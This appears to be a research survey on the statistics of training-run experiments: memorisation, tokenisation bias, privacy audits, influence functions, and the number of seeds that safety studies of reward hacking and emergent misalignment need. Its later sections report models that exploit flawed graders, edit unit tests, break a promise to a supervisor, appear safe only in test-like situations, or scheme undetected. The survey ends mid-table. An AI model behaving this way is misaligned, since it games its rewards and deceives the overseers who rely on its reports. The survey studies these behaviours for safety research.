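Lesci and colleagues followed about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts through 96 checkpoints, in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Training on a text left a trace at first, but for many groups of texts it was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. Traces were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and texts seen late in training had the strongest traces at the end. The pattern in the 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the largest model well. But all the models saw the data in the same order, so this agreement does not show what would happen with a different order.

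Earlier researchers trained many models with and without a text and averaged over the runs. Lesci and colleagues point out that this average describes memorisation by an architecture, while their own estimate describes memorisation by one particular model. This is the same distinction as between a recipe and a model.

### An arbitrary cutoff

Vocabulary poses a harder problem, because developers do not choose its entries at random. If "hello" is in a model's vocabulary, the model reads it as one token. If not, the model may read it as "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) studied how much being in the vocabulary changes the probability that a model gives to a word. Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because those inside are generally more common.

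Popular methods build a vocabulary by adding one entry at a time and stopping at a size fixed in advance, such as 32,000. The last entries added closely resemble the first ones left out, so regression discontinuity can be used to compare them. The researchers continued the ranking past the cutoff to find the entries that would have come next. They then measured the log-probability that the trained model gave to the characters of each entry on both sides of the cutoff, and fitted a smooth trend with a jump there. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, the jump is the effect of being in the vocabulary.

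In a model with 57 million weights, entries just inside the cutoff had an average log-probability of −7.72 nats, and those just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats makes the entries inside more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no difference, because the text is the same however a tokeniser divides it. The difference grew over most of training, even as the models improved.

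This estimate applies to adding a single entry near the cutoff. To study the effect of vocabulary size, Lesci and colleagues had to train separate models with 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 entries, because each run has only one vocabulary size.

### Coin flips and privacy

Privacy researchers can assign their units at random, which removes the need to assume parallel trends or a smooth ranking. A training method is differentially private, with parameter ε, if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. (The full definition also allows for rare exceptions.) A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit, which can expose a mistake in the proof or the software. Auditors used to train hundreds of models with and without a chosen example. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One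 (1) Training Run*, replaced these with one run and many canaries:

1. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

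Under differential privacy, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This maximum is 50% if ε is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 98% if it is 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than if the guesses were independent and each were correct with that maximum probability. For example, if 85 guesses out of 100 are correct, ε is at least about 1.25 with 95% confidence. For an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, they got a lower limit of 1.8 from a single run.

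The lower limit can be far too low. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the example of a method that reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Anyone who knew all but one of the coin flips could work out the last one with certainty, so the method offers no privacy. But an auditor who knows none of the flips can do no better than chance on any canary. The canaries' effects hide each other, but this cannot cause a false alarm. Keinan and colleagues recover some of the lost information by telling the auditor the true answer after each guess.

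### Estimating removal without retraining

Difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity give averages over many units. Influence functions aim to estimate the effect of removing one training example, using only the finished model. If the developer had given that example slightly less weight, the lowest point of the loss would have moved slightly. The gradient (the slope of the example's loss) and the curvature of the total loss determine how far it moves. Extending this small change to full removal gives

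θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, x),

where θ is the model's weights, N is the number of training examples, ∇L(θ, x) is the gradient for example x, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature.

The formula works well for simple models. For example, a model with one weight can learn the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. If the average is 5, removing the number 15 lowers it by 10/99, or 0.101. The influence function predicts a drop of 10/100, or 0.100.

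The derivation requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, with a single lowest point that training has reached. Language models typically meet none of these conditions, as Lesci and colleagues note in their work on memorisation. The formula gives a new low point close to the old one, but a large network can end up far away when retrained, as Speck and Shepard's changed runs did.

Influence functions and retraining disagree partly because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that "influence" has a definite meaning only once researchers specify the behaviour they are measuring, the change to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. Influence functions usually estimate the loss on a query after a tiny change in the example's weight, assuming the model settles at a nearby minimum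 of the training loss. Leave-one-out retraining removes the example and trains a new model.

To show that these choices matter even without approximation error, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures. Its loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate the effects accurately and rank the training examples by influence. The ranking based on one further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking based on settling at a new low point. Replacing the loss on the query with the model's raw score for a label also changed the ranking considerably. In a second set of tests, with the definition fixed, the approximations became less accurate as the change to the model grew.

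A developer who asks which documents made a model refuse a request therefore has to specify an outcome and a comparison. The outcome could be the probability of a particular refusal or whether the model refuses at all. The comparison could be with a slightly adjusted version of this model or with a new run that leaves out the documents. If the new run also uses a new seed, the effect averaged over seeds describes the training recipe, and a small adjustment to one model can't substitute for that average.

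### When one unit affects another

König and colleagues, including Bordt and Pawelczyk, offer a common framework for judging such designs. Any design that uses less compute than their ideal experiment needs extra assumptions. The framework groups the ways these assumptions can fail under four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences.

| Validity | Question | Possible failure in a single run |
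|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the amount of data? | Too few canaries give a very loose limit |
| Internal | Does the estimate reflect a real causal effect? | Training on one document changes the result for another |
| External | Does the effect carry over to the case of interest? | An average over documents hides one that the model memorised completely |
| Construct | Do the change and the outcome match the question? | A tiny change in an example's weight stands in for removing it |

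In single-run designs, the main threat is to internal validity. The comparisons assume no interference, which means that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment:

Y_i(a₁, …, a_n) = Y_i(a_i),

where Y_i is the outcome of unit i and a_i is the treatment it receives.

However, all units in a run share the same weights, so training on one document changes the weights the model uses for every other document. König and colleagues find that researchers have paid this problem little attention.

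Interference can change what a comparison within one run measures, though the comparison may still be useful. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 reports of one event and holds back some similar reports. Compared with a run that had none of the 1,000, the model's log-probability is 10 nats higher on the reports it trained on and 4 nats higher on those held back. The 6-nat difference within the run is a fair estimate of how much the log-probability of one report would fall if the developer left out that report and kept the other 999. If the developer left out all 1,000, the log-probability would fall by 10 nats. Anyone deciding whether to filter a topic out of the training data needs the 10-nat figure.

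### One unit per run

Spillover can be complete for a run-level trait. If a set of documents gives the model a goal, the model has that goal whether a tester asks about a document from the set or a held-out one. In the example above, both groups would show the full effect of 10, so the difference between them would be zero. The single-run designs work because one run contains thousands of documents, vocabulary entries or canaries with separate outcomes. A goal has only one outcome per run, so its control has to be another run.

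In the poisoning experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk could detect a serious trait, a backdoor, within one run because they had chosen the trigger themselves. Many other phrases could have served as the trigger, so the phrase is the experimental unit and the unused phrases are its controls. When a goal arises without anyone planning it, the developer has no known trigger and no set of unused alternatives to serve as controls.

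Every unit in a run also shares the same seed. If training on 144 copies of a benchmark question inflated scores by 19 points with one seed and by 12 with another, no comparison within the first run could reveal the difference.

Keinan and colleagues describe an extreme case of this limit: a training recipe that reveals all its training data with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, the best possible auditor guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + p/2, which is 52.5% if p is 5%. But in 19 runs out of 20 the auditor learns nothing, whether there are a thousand canaries or a million. The recipe's failure rate is p, and a thousand canaries with no sign of a leak count as only one clean run. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore 95%.

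## Repeated reinforcement-learning runs in tests of safety methods

To find out how reliably a method prevents unwanted behaviour, researchers have to repeat the training, or at least the stage in which the behaviour appears. A few groups have done this for reinforcement learning, mostly with two or three seeds per method.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. When the scoring has a flaw, training can reinforce reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended.

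Chance can matter more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, where runs with the same setup usually learn from the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a run can reinforce a reward hack only if the model happens to produce one.

### Runs that hack and runs that hardly do

*Steering RL Training* compares ways of preventing reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The model was trained on programming problems with a deliberate flaw in the grading. Before training, it exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Without any safeguard, every run learned to exploit it, typically after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and the finished models did so 79% of the time.

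The researchers used a monitor to flag suspected hacks, then either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers or screened those answers out of the training. They tested each method with several monitors and did three runs with different random seeds for each combination. Each run took about three hours. They counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers at some step.

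| Monitor | Response to flagged answers | Hacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's internal activity | Penalty | 0 of 3 |
| Correct labels with 10% flipped | Penalty | 1 of 3 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | Screening | 1 of 3 |
| Another language model as judge | Screening | 2 of 3 |

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over seeds can be far from the rate in any single run. Runs that used the monitor with 10% of its labels flipped had an average hacking rate of 15%. If two of these runs stayed near zero, the third must have reached about 45%. A developer who trained only one model with this safeguard would probably have seen almost no hacking and could have concluded that the safeguard worked.

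### What three or five runs can establish

Three seeds can reveal that outcomes vary, but they rarely show which of two methods is better. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare such small sets of runs. It starts by supposing that the methods are equally good, so that only chance determined how the bad runs fell between them. With n runs per method and b bad runs in all, the probability that the first method has k of the bad runs is

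C(n, k) × C(n, b − k) / C(2n, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The p-value is the total probability of the observed split and of every split that is no more likely. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference.

Even if all three runs of one method go bad and all three of the other stay clean, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. There are C(6, 3), or 20, ways to choose which three of the six runs are bad, and in two of them all the bad runs belong to one method. Three runs per method can therefore never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. If only one run goes bad, p is 1, because that run must belong to one method or the other.

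| First method, bad runs | Second method, bad runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 0.0502 |

The last row is the hard case for safety work. A method that eliminates a failure affecting one run in five would be valuable, but a comparison of 25 runs with the method and 25 without it would fall just short of the threshold, even if exactly one in five of the runs without it failed.

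In *Steering RL Training*, the probe with a penalty did better than the monitor with 10% of its labels flipped, although the probe was less accurate. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking. That may be true, but hacking in 0 of 3 runs against 1 of 3 is no evidence of a difference. Pooling the five monitors, with three seeds each, helps a little. Hacking exceeded 20% in 4 of 15 screening runs and 1 of 15 penalty runs (p = 0.33).

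The researchers also report much smaller p-values from a test that averages over the three seeds and treats each programming problem as the unit of analysis. This test can show that these particular models differ from the baseline models, but not that models trained with three new seeds would differ in the same way.

Fisher's test can also be too cautious, because it doesn't use information from other runs. Suppose many earlier runs have shown that an untreated recipe fails at least 90% of the time. If a new safeguard did nothing, the probability of three clean runs with it would be at most one in a thousand. Three clean runs would therefore be good evidence that the safeguard has some effect, but not that it is reliable, because by the formula for clean runs the failure rate with the safeguard could still be as high as 63%.

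### One variant that stayed clean in every seed

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a way to stop bad behaviour from spreading beyond the setting in which a model learns it. They first trained a model with 120 billion weights on synthetic documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a special mode, marked by an invented word, and behave well outside it. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for giving dangerous advice while its instructions placed it in that mode. They then removed the invented word from the instructions and checked whether the model behaved well.

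One variant of the documents covered risky advice, a second covered AI systems acting harmfully on their own initiative, a third covered systems helping malicious users, and a fourth mixed all three. O'Brien and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a simpler method that skips the documents and openly instructs the model to behave badly during reinforcement learning.

Without any of these measures, the model became misaligned on nearly every test question, including questions unrelated to the training. Only the mixed documents kept misalignment near zero in every seed. Misalignment spread in at least one seed with each of the other three variants and with inoculation prompting.

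O'Brien and colleagues report using three seeds for most models in a second experiment, which also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions. If the first experiment also used three, the mixed documents had no bad runs out of three, and comparing them with a method that had one bad run would give p = 1, while comparing them with a method that had three would give p = 0.10. The mixed documents also stand out partly because they did best among five methods. If all five had a 50% failure rate, there would be a 49% chance that at least one had no bad runs in three seeds. In the second experiment, inoculation prompting did better than the mixed documents on questions without added formatting instructions.

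Results varied between seeds partly because runs of the same model began to misbehave several hundred steps apart, and some had not begun when training stopped at 2,000 steps. A run that showed no misbehavior might therefore have developed it with more training. The ability to follow formatting instructions rose steadily and similarly in every run, so a developer could have judged that ability, but not the misalignment, from one seed.

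Models trained with three different seeds also behaved differently when the researchers gave them an unfamiliar instruction, telling them that they were not in the special mode. One was misaligned on both sets of questions. Another still gave risky advice but was less misaligned on general questions. The third was less misaligned on both sets, but none of the three behaved well throughout.

The clean seeds also all branched from one model that had already been trained on the mixed documents, so they are weaker evidence about the whole recipe than full replicates would be. O'Brien and colleagues later repeated the document stage with a fresh sample of similar text of the same size. In a test that used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) instead of reinforcement learning, the new model was almost as well protected as the old one. It gave misaligned answers to 26% of questions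 about risky advice and 19% of broader questions, compared with 21% and 17% for the old model. Under reinforcement learning, its protection was much weaker. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that chance helps to determine whether the document stage gives lasting protection.

The same problem affects their search for the best amount of text. In the supervised test, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with larger amounts. But they ran the document stage only once for each amount. The error bars come from five fine-tuned models that share that run, so they don't include random variation between runs of the document stage.

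With so few seeds, the treatment of failed runs can also affect the results. O'Brien and colleagues report excluding two inoculation-prompting runs from the second experiment, one because the model's ability to follow instructions collapsed and the other because they had evaluated only half of the run. They later added a replacement. If they had excluded a run because it misbehaved, the result would have changed from one bad run in four to no bad runs in three.

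### The same overall rate in different forms

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they trained four models on documents about the hacks, then ran reinforcement learning twice on each model with different seeds.

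Whether a model learned to hack depended on the model, not the seed. Both sizes of Olmo 3 learned to hack in both runs, and neither size of GPT-OSS did in either run. The misalignment that followed was less consistent. The table shows the average over six tests and the results of two of them, Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption.

| Model | Seed | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
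|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages are fairly close within each model, but the smaller model's first seed misbehaved far more often than its second on Frame Colleague. Even with only 100 answers per run, sampling error would almost never produce a 26-point gap. In another version of the experiment, which also described the hacks in the model's instructions, the smaller model's two seeds scored 44% and 71% on the same test.

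The larger model appears less misaligned than the smaller one in both of its runs. But two runs per model are too few to test the difference between sizes. Even if both runs of one model were misaligned and neither run of the other was, the p-value would be 0.33.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause it, using one seed for each combination of model and dataset. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. But the two seeds of the larger Olmo model also had nearly the same average and different results on the individual tests. With one seed per combination, nobody can tell how much of a model's pattern comes from the model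 and the data, and how much from the seed.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control with the same seed on harmless answers to the same prompts. They argue that differences between a model and its control therefore cannot come from training randomness. This claim is too strong, because the effect of the harmful answers could still be larger or smaller with another seed. Measuring that variation with five seeds would increase the benchmark's fine-tuning runs, including controls, from about 200 to about 1,000.

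### An effect that changed sign

Changing the random seed can also reverse the direction of an effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and the researchers wanted to know whether the decisions depended on the content of that reasoning. This measures how far an overseer can trust the stated reasoning, not whether the model misbehaves.

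Mendi and Bent compared two changes to the original model's reasoning. Cutting it off halfway altered 27.7% of the model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler altered 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the content of the reasoning had some influence, beyond the presence of text. They then trained three seeds with a reward for correct decisions, and three with an added bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

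| Seed | Reward for accuracy only | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of these six results was statistically significant on its own. A researcher who had done only the second accuracy run could have reported a negative effect with a p-value of 0.0015. That p-value was calculated across test conversations, so it applies to only one trained model.

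The choice of seeds also determines whether the bonus seems to work. Comparing the second run of each kind suggests that the bonus raised dependence on the reasoning by 0.18, while comparing the third runs suggests a drop of 0.047. Average dependence was higher with the bonus, at 0.084 against 0.029, but half of the possible ways to divide the six results into two groups of three give a difference at least as large. Mendi and Bent therefore count each training run as one data point when they compare rewards, and find no clear benefit from the bonus.

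### Changes that hardly mattered

Not every study of misalignment finds such sensitivity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice using several learning schedules, which set how the size of the weight adjustments changes during training. They looked for a schedule that let the model learn the bad advice equally well while behaving better on other subjects.

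The researchers found no convincing case of a model that had learned the bad advice better than another and also behaved better. Among pairs of runs in which the better-behaved model also had the lower training loss, the largest gap in behaviour was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100 on the biggest sets of questions. Models that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly generally showed more broad misbehaviour. On a set of 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84.

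On the 24 questions often used to measure emergent misalignment, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points. The gaps also shrank when Zhang and colleagues tested the same runs on larger samples from the other question sets. Much of the apparent difference between runs therefore came from the choice of questions. Differences between seeds on a single narrow test, such as Frame Colleague, may likewise be weak evidence of how the models differ in general.

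Zhang and colleagues varied schedules but not seeds, and they used supervised fine-tuning on one dataset. All their runs trained on the same harmful answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the training data depend on what the model happens to try. Their result is good evidence that this kind of misalignment does not depend on the details of the schedule, but it does not show that a reward-hacking run would be equally repeatable.

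Other small changes to a recipe can have large effects. In O'Brien and colleagues' supervised experiments, settings chosen for the model with 120 billion weights did not work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied altered recipes more systematically, using small networks that learned to find objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape. An agent trained to reach red crosses might have learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses, much as the BERT models could learn more than one rule from the same sentences. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each with a different sequence of one or two goals. To find out what each agent had learned to seek, they placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs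 of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This shows that an agent's choices were consistent with each other, but not yet that its training explains them.

The training did affect preferences in regular ways. Shape usually influenced an agent's preferences more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change what the agent ended up seeking, even with the same amount of training.

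Brown and Young built a simple model to predict an agent's preferences from its training sequence alone. The model uses a few variables to represent what the agent values and simulates how each stage of training would change them. They fitted and tested it on a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They report strong predictive accuracy, including for types of training sequence that were not used to fit it.

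This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know what a slightly different recipe would have produced. The predictions use only the recipe, so they could not be accurate if the seed largely determined an agent's goal. But the developer would first need many runs of related recipes to fit such a model, and frontier training involves far more than a choice between colours and shapes. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence. The 96 agents with two goals in the main set branched from 12 first-stage runs, so any accident in a first-stage run affected all eight agents that branched from it.

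## OpenAI's o3 reinforcement-learning run seen at four checkpoints

A reinforcement-learning run for a commercial model is much harder to repeat than the experiments in the previous section, but researchers can study one such run in depth. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a run behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. They tested four checkpoints, from early to late in the run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The later the checkpoint, the more its behaviour tended to depend on what it believed its grader would reward.

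The grader is the program or model that scores attempts during training. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it has some notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a trick such as skipping difficult tests without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker may never cheat if it expects honest work to score best. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

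### Why the same run could have looked clean

Suppose a developer wants honest answers and the grader rewards them. A model that cares about the developer's wishes and a model that cares only about the reward will both answer honestly. They earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either, as with BERT's two rules. If both models behave alike on a test, passing it doesn't show which kind of model training produced.

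Adding more honesty tests may not help, because a reward-seeker can treat each one as another graded task. Scores can even improve as the problem gets worse. In the controlled experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, ordinary performance sometimes stayed level or rose while a hidden shortcut became more common. One such shortcut was to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test.

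The o3 checkpoints showed visible signs of reward-seeking. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the checkpoint answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Someone reading these transcripts would have found reward-seeking but no clear sign that it was increasing, although the late checkpoint searched for grading files more often.

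### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues test whether a model's belief about the grader affects its behaviour by changing that belief. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, written as if a claim were true. They don't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

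In early trials, the researchers changed the belief about one party at a time, and the results were ambiguous. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a checkpoint learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that the leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with single quotation marks, the gap is

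R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two copies are twins, as defined earlier. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In most tests the method identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The original model had already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users in all four tests.

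### A growing gap

For the o3 run, Højmark and colleagues used three coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The four parties make six pairs. For each pair and habit, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, which made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 in all. They gave these models 14 coding tests. Ten placed the coding in a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

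Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The pairs without the grader changed much less. Like the held-out texts in difference-in-differences, they show how much would have changed anyway. For pairs with the grader, the researchers were more than 95% confident of a rise in 27 of the 42 combinations of test and pair, and a fall was more likely than a rise in only one. For pairs without the grader, they were that confident of a rise in six of 42.

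Højmark and colleagues then used the method to study honesty. In one test, the model needed a certain tool to finish a programming task, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

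| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

The belief training changed these rates. Before it, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time and the early one well over 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the documents lowered most of the rates by making honesty more prominent in general. An ordinary run of this test would therefore have caught the promise-breaking. But if the developer had responded by rewarding honesty and the rate had then fallen to 9%, the developer could easily have concluded that the model had become honest, when it had only learned what the grader rewarded.

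### Two ways of measuring that disagree

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt, which did not show the same trend. Both checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one did not consistently do so more than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap against the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. On five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

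The researchers think the late checkpoint's answers were a poor guide to its preferences because it reasoned more about whether it was in a test. It was also worse at following instructions in general. This explanation is plausible, but they had expected reward-seeking to rise, and they treat the lack of a rise as evidence against the prompt-based method. Both methods had passed a check on models with known preferences. The best reasons to trust the document-based method more are that it puts no visible conflict in the prompt for the model to recognise, and that it also detected a difference in models that other researchers had trained to hack.

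Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning. Among the longest answers to the ten dilemmas, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. The growing gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger tendency to please the grader. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten dilemmas, so the check is weaker than that probability suggests.

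### What the researchers repeated

The o3 study repeated some parts of its measurement many times, but it examined only one training run. Repeating a measurement reduces the error in what researchers know about that run, but it doesn't show how runs differ.

| Part of the study | Number | Source of error it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per fine-tuned model on each test | About 300 | Luck in individual answers |
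| Coding tests | 14 | Quirks of a single test |
| Fine-tuned models per checkpoint | 36, one for each setting | Some of the luck in belief training |
| Checkpoints | 4 | Quirks of one moment in the run |
| Reinforcement-learning runs | 1 | None |

The researchers give a probability of 1.000, to three decimals, that the average gap rose for each pair with the grader. Their calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers. It treats the fine-tuned models as fixed, so it does not cover how the results might change if the belief training were repeated, let alone the reinforcement learning.

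Højmark and colleagues repeated the belief training within only one setting, and they did so on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model than o3, using an earlier version of the method. The five fine-tuned models chose the same coding style between 82% and 86% of the time. This consistency is reassuring, but any two of the models shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. For the coding habits, the variety of settings makes up for much of the lack of repeats. The average gap for each pair at each checkpoint comes from six fine-tuned models, and chance would have had to push all three averages in the same direction.

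The honesty result rests on only four fine-tuned models, one for each cell of the table. The researchers found a similar pattern on a second test, about falsifying reports, but they used the same four models and did not repeat the belief training. But the effect is large. The gap grew by 62 points between the checkpoints, and it would still have grown by 22 if all four rates were wrong by 10 points in the least favourable direction.

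So the trend in this run is well measured, provided that the method measures what it should. But the run is only one observation of the recipe. By the same reasoning as the earlier bound, one run in which reward-seeking rose excludes, at the 95% level, only recipes under which it would rise for fewer than 5% of seeds. The run therefore shows that reward-seeking can increase over a run of this kind, but not that it usually does. Højmark and colleagues list the single run as a limitation. They think it is indicative of real training runs more broadly, but accept that other setups could differ.

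### Evidence from other runs

There is some evidence that the result is more general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) graded the solutions, and both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in this training, compared each model with its original version on short Python tasks. They used one of the three coding habits and averaged over the three pairs with the grader.

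| Model | Gap in the original | Gap after learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These runs started from other models, one of them from another company, and the gap moved in the same direction as in o3. This makes it less likely that the o3 trend was due to chance in a single run. But the researchers chose these models because they had learned to hack. The comparison is evidence that training that rewards hacking also increases reward-seeking, and ordinary capabilities training may reward hacking far less. The increase was also four times as large in one model as in the other. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to hack more strongly, which would explain the difference, but with one run per model, some of it could also be chance.

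Reports from Anthropic add less direct evidence. A monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, and unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training in Claude Fable 5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, points out that awareness of a grader is not the same as seeking its approval. Still, the Anthropic findings provide evidence from separate runs, which further measurements on the o3 checkpoints could not.

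There is also a theoretical reason to expect the trend in other runs. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works this way, the training recipe creates the pressure toward reward-seeking, and most replicates should be subject to it. Such a simple model cannot establish how much variety a real run needs, or how much replicates near that threshold would differ.

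### Training-Run Assessments

Højmark and colleagues recommend that developers check for reward-seeking during training and not only after deployment. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further and argues that outsiders should examine the training behind every frontier release. (Apollo Research intends to offer this service, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

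Apollo Research's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It says tests of the finished model can miss a schemer if the model is good at judging when it can misbehave unseen and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, the model may still make mistakes or spell out its reasoning, and later training may then hide these signs. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. It also accepts that scheming could be undetectable throughout training, in which case examining the run would not help either.

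The proposal has three parts, which differ in how much the developer must reveal.

| Part | What the assessor examines | What it could uncover |
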